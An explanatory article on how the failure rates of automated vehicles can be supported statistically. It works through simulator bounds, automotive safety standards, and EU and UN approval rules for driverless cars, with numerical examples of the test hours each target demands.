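The real failure probability is at most the simulated failure probability plus the probability that the simulator and the real system disagree. If 3,000 paired trials show no disagreement, the probability of disagreement is below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Even if the simulated failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁹, the bound on the real one is just over 10⁻³, and 3,000 real trials without a failure would give about the same bound with no simulator. To get a tighter bound, engineers have to assume something about the disagreements, for example that few of them are real failures that the simulator records as successes.

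Tail models have the same weakness, and they can also go out of date. Pasche and colleagues left out the river data after 1999 because the distribution had shifted substantially, but a flood defence designed that year from the earlier data would still have been in use.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the general problem, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. A calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If p is the calculated failure probability and p′ the probability if the model is wrong, then

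P(failure) = P(model sound) × p + P(model wrong) × p′

Suppose a simulation gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineers are 99.9% sure the simulator is right, and the rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour if it were wrong. The overall rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and 91% of that comes from the chance that the simulator is wrong. A better sampler or a longer run would improve the estimate of only the other 9%.

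Real testing can at least limit p′, because 300,000 hours without a failure support a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour whether or not the simulator is right. The second term would then fall to 10⁻⁹ only if the chance that the simulator is wrong were at most one in 10,000. Supporting that with a track record would take about 30,000 earlier simulators of the same kind, all of them right.

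## Automotive standards and vehicle approval rules

A carmaker that relies on a simulator or on redundant channels to claim a low failure rate has to persuade an approval authority or, in the United States, certify its own cars. Four industry documents guide its argument. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning, and UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Of the four, only ISO 26262 contains fixed failure rates, and they don't apply to a neural network's mistakes.

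### A target for broken hardware

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, based on how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. For random hardware failures, the standard suggests a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at levels B and C. Each figure applies to one safety goal, such as preventing unintended full braking. The standard presents these rates as design guidance without absolute significance, and companies may instead derive a target from earlier designs that have proved reliable.

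Engineers show by calculation that a design meets the level D target. Suppose a braking controller's chip fails dangerously once per million hours, and self-tests catch 99.5% of those failures in time to bring the car to a safe state. The remaining rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, half the permitted rate. Testing the target directly would take 300 million hours without a failure.

Software has no target failure rate. As in aviation, developers instead follow methods that become stricter as the safety level rises. If a pedestrian-detection network runs on this chip, the hardware calculation covers faults such as a broken memory cell, but not pedestrians the network misses while the hardware is working, so the chip could meet the 10⁻⁸ target even if the network missed one pedestrian in a hundred.

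### Harm without a fault

Such a miss falls under ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) makes the same division in its guidance on the EU approval rules, assigning hardware and electronic failures to ISO 26262 and "functional insufficiencies" to ISO 21448. These insufficiencies can come from the specification, for example when nobody thought of a scenario, or from the implementation, for example when a sensor performs poorly in certain weather.

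ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test a known hazardous scenario and then improve the system or restrict its use. They first have to find the unknown ones through analysis, simulation or driving. The aim is to make the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough, which is difficult because nobody can count the unknown scenarios.

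The standard calls for an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk that is tolerable, and a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets that criterion. For example, the acceptance criterion might be a maximum rate of serious injuries, and the validation target might be a number of hours to drive without the dangerous behaviour.

Dangerous behaviour usually harms nobody, so the permitted rate of the behaviour can be much higher than the permitted rate of harm. An annex to the standard derives it along these lines:

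R = A / (P(exposure) × P(not avoided) × P(serious injury))

Here A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the permitted rate of the behaviour. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the behaviour's rate is no higher than R takes about 3/R hours of driving without the behaviour.

Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and its maker accepts one serious injury from this per 100 million hours. The middle column of the table uses averages for all driving. The last column assumes the false braking happens mainly under motorway bridges in dense traffic.

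| | Average driving | Under bridges in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle is close behind | 20% | 80% |
| It fails to stop in time | 10% | 10% |
| The collision seriously injures someone | 5% | 20% |
| Serious injuries per false braking | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Permitted false brakings per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | 300,000 | 4.8 million |

Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours. The figure in the average column is lower by a factor of a thousand, but it applies only if false braking is no more likely when another car is close behind. The developers may not know before the drive what triggers false braking, so they can't be sure which column applies.

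If the behaviour never occurs in 300,000 hours of test driving, that result puts an upper bound on the combined rate of its triggers, including unknown ones. The bound applies only to this behaviour and to roads like those in the test. The same hours can also count as a test of other behaviours if the developers check for them.

### Machine learning and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two older standards to systems that contain AI. (ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) Developers use the vehicle's safety requirements to derive requirements for the learned component, including measurable ones. They then specify what each dataset must contain, check it for gaps and errors, and keep training and test data separate. They must also explain, in an assurance argument, why the remaining errors are tolerable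 in the whole system.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a minimum number of images or a maximum error rate for all components. The developer has to choose a metric, justify the target and show that the dataset is large and representative enough to support it. Even when the developer follows the document, showing a miss rate of one in a million with a distribution-free test still requires three million independent cases at 95% confidence.

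Some governments want to move further towards regulating process. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to a UN group on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises documents from UN meetings on vehicle rules, the system would regulate AI through organisational processes and avoid the need to re-approve updated models. That would help companies that retrain often, but test results for the old version don't automatically apply to the new one.

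UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to provide a safety case for the whole autonomous product. The case must address a long list of topics, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or a number of test miles. An assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

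The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If the case claims that the car brakes falsely at most once in 100,000 hours, the operator counts false brakings. If there are too many, the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

Indicators like this give warning much sooner than deaths do. At the claimed rate, a fleet of 1,500 cars that each drive ten hours a day should brake falsely about four times in four weeks. If the operator investigates at ten or more, it has a 1% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detecting a tripled rate within the four weeks. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same fleet would average one death in nearly two years.

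It is less clear what near misses imply about deaths. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research to a UN working group on indicators computed from recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better of two indicators, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If we pick a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random, the indicator rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. This ranking is useful, but it doesn't establish that a fleet with half as many close approaches will have half as many deaths, especially when the recordings come from human drivers and the fleet is automated.

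### One death in ten million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles for uses such as passenger services in a predefined area. The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion that "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market, but this is not a legal limit. The manufacturer may use other metrics if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations.

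Showing this rate at 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's driverless cars had driven by the end of June 2026. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete those hours. The requirement would rise to 47 million hours if there were one death and 63 million if there were two.

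A car that only just meets the criterion would almost certainly fail this test, and a much better one could fail too:

| True rate, deaths per hour | Chance of 30 million hours without a death |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 22% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 55% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 74% |

Such a record is hard to collect before wide deployment because the EU's small-series scheme lets a manufacturer register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. If it registered that many every January and each vehicle drove ten hours a day, the fleet would take nearly three years to reach 30 million hours, and all of that driving would happen after approval.

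*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting the limit, but only for automated valet parking, where cars drive themselves at up to 30 km/h. It adds technical requirements and test scenarios for parking and leaves the indicative fatality rate unchanged.

The regulation also contains ordinary pass-or-fail requirements. For example, when another vehicle cuts in and the automated car is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact and the other vehicle was visible early enough. The time limit is longer for vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers. An authority can check this on a track, but a few successful runs can't show how often the car would fail in traffic.

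### Three ways to support the rate

The JRC's guidance is voluntary. It describes three approaches to measuring the risk from functional insufficiencies, which manufacturers may combine.

The most common approach is to simulate many scenarios and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in a hundred hours, the simulated car crashes in one of 100,000 such cut-ins, and one crash in a hundred kills one person. This scenario contributes 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or 1% of the indicative rate. The calculated total omits any scenario that nobody listed, however dangerous it is.

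The JRC acknowledges that crash databases are hard to break down by the conditions of a particular operational design domain and contain few of the most severe crashes. It also acknowledges that the result depends on complete scenarios and accurate models of the car's weaknesses. The guidance describes an overall risk that combines the risks of all scenarios, but warns that adding them up can lead to wrong conclusions, because the cases that matter tend to arise in rare and unusual conditions.

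Alternatively, the developer replays complete recorded trips with a new version of the software and counts the simulated crashes. The same recordings can test every new release. But a million recorded hours without a simulated death would support only a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, thirty times the indicative one. The developer can do better by counting all simulated crashes and estimating what share would be fatal, as in the false-braking example. Another weakness is that recorded traffic doesn't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, a recorded car behind may hit the simulated car, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

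Finally, the developer can use real driving and divide the permitted rate among parts that must all fail at once. With two independent channels, each may fail 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, and 9,500 failure-free hours for each would support that rate at 95% confidence. The JRC requires the system's architecture to justify "a certain degree of statistical independence" but doesn't specify how much. As with Mobileye's two channels, the calculation is invalid if the channels share a cause of failure.

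This option is also harder to use for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a system has no separate channels unless the designers add them. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, citing their limited transparency and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident.

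The 10⁻⁷ figure may also be too lenient by the regulation's own standard. According to the JRC, it comes from aggregate accident data and doesn't account for careful drivers or the state of technology, although manufacturers must consider both where data are available. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, showing that a system matches them would take 60 million failure-free hours.

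### The UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under an agreement whose members include the United States and China, and each country decides how to put the regulation into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals.

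Regulation No. 185 is not in force as of early December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will become binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

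Neither draft contains a maximum death rate. The forum's record, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), describes the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The central principle, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

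No accident database shows how often such drivers crash, because police reports don't record how careful a driver usually is. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark and has the same gap. The draft UN guidance asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept, so two companies could choose different crash rates and both comply.

Some requirements in the draft global regulation are absolute. One, quoted in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No amount of driving can prove that the collision rate is zero, so in practice the authority has to judge whether the safety case makes such collisions improbable enough. The United Kingdom has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no corresponding provision for assessing them.

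Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the global text into binding rules. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a braking distance meets that requirement more easily than the absence of "unreasonable risk". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked for technical data and comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The agency is now updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case.

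### Is a good average enough?

Supporters of a numerical threshold have a good argument against these rules. Without a number, a company can write a persuasive safety case for a car that is more dangerous than the company thinks, and outsiders can't easily prove it wrong. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about aviation software. With a published threshold, competitors would also face the same standard, and a regulator would have to state openly how many deaths it is prepared to accept.

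Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the first draft of UL 4600, objects to treating automated cars as safe enough just because they are safer than human drivers on average, though he doesn't object to the comparison itself. His reasons concern unknown events, how risk is distributed, and how the company acts after something goes wrong.

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 hours on average. If there are ten equally common kinds of surprise, three million hours of driving will reveal any given kind with 95% probability, and fixing the kinds found will remove nearly all the danger. If the same overall rate comes from 100,000 equally common kinds, the same driving will produce about 30 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, and fixing them will remove only about 0.03% of the danger. Koopman calls such rare surprises a heavy tail, and he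 doubts that finding and fixing them one at a time will make a car safe.

Average safety can also improve while some people become less safe. The table shows an invented example in which human drivers just meet the EU's indicative rate.

| Deaths per billion hours | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Automated cars could cause 30% fewer deaths overall but kill twice as many pedestrians. To rule this out directly, a manufacturer would have to show a pedestrian death rate below 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which takes 150 million hours without a pedestrian death. Requiring fairness between groups therefore increases the evidence needed, here fivefold. Some harms don't appear in crash rates. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) considers hazards that include injuries from hard braking or a moving door, and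 an assault or a medical emergency on board.

Cruise is a clear example of Koopman's concern about incidents. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report. One crash hardly changes a fleet's average, but concealing it keeps regulators and other developers from correcting the fault.

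Developers largely accept that an average isn't enough. Mobileye makes that point in its safety methodology, and Waymo assesses new software on several criteria, including its behavior around pedestrians and cyclists as well as its predicted crash risk. Carmakers welcomed the UN texts, according to UNECE, but many developers resist a fixed threshold that they would have to demonstrate before release. The arithmetic supports their objection, since demonstrating even the EU's indicative rate would take a fleet larger than Waymo's.

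The industry also argues that a fleet's average already reflects rare events, including those nobody has identified, in proportion to how often they occur. This is true if the fleet has driven enough representative miles. The argument doesn't help before release, when there are few miles, or after a move to a new city, where the rare events may be different.

The counterargument to the demand for fairness is that delaying automated cars also causes deaths. In the invented example, keeping human drivers instead of automated cars prevents 20 pedestrian deaths per billion hours of driving but causes 50 more deaths among people in vehicles. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a moral and political question. A safety case at least has to show the trade-off to the authority, whereas a single threshold for total deaths would hide it.

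Honest reporting of incidents is easier to require because it doesn't need a large sample. The UN texts require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Governments are still working out the details. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group plans to discuss in-service reporting and how to assess the "competent and careful" driver at its next meeting, planned for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. The group's proposals for amending the rules are due by January 2029.
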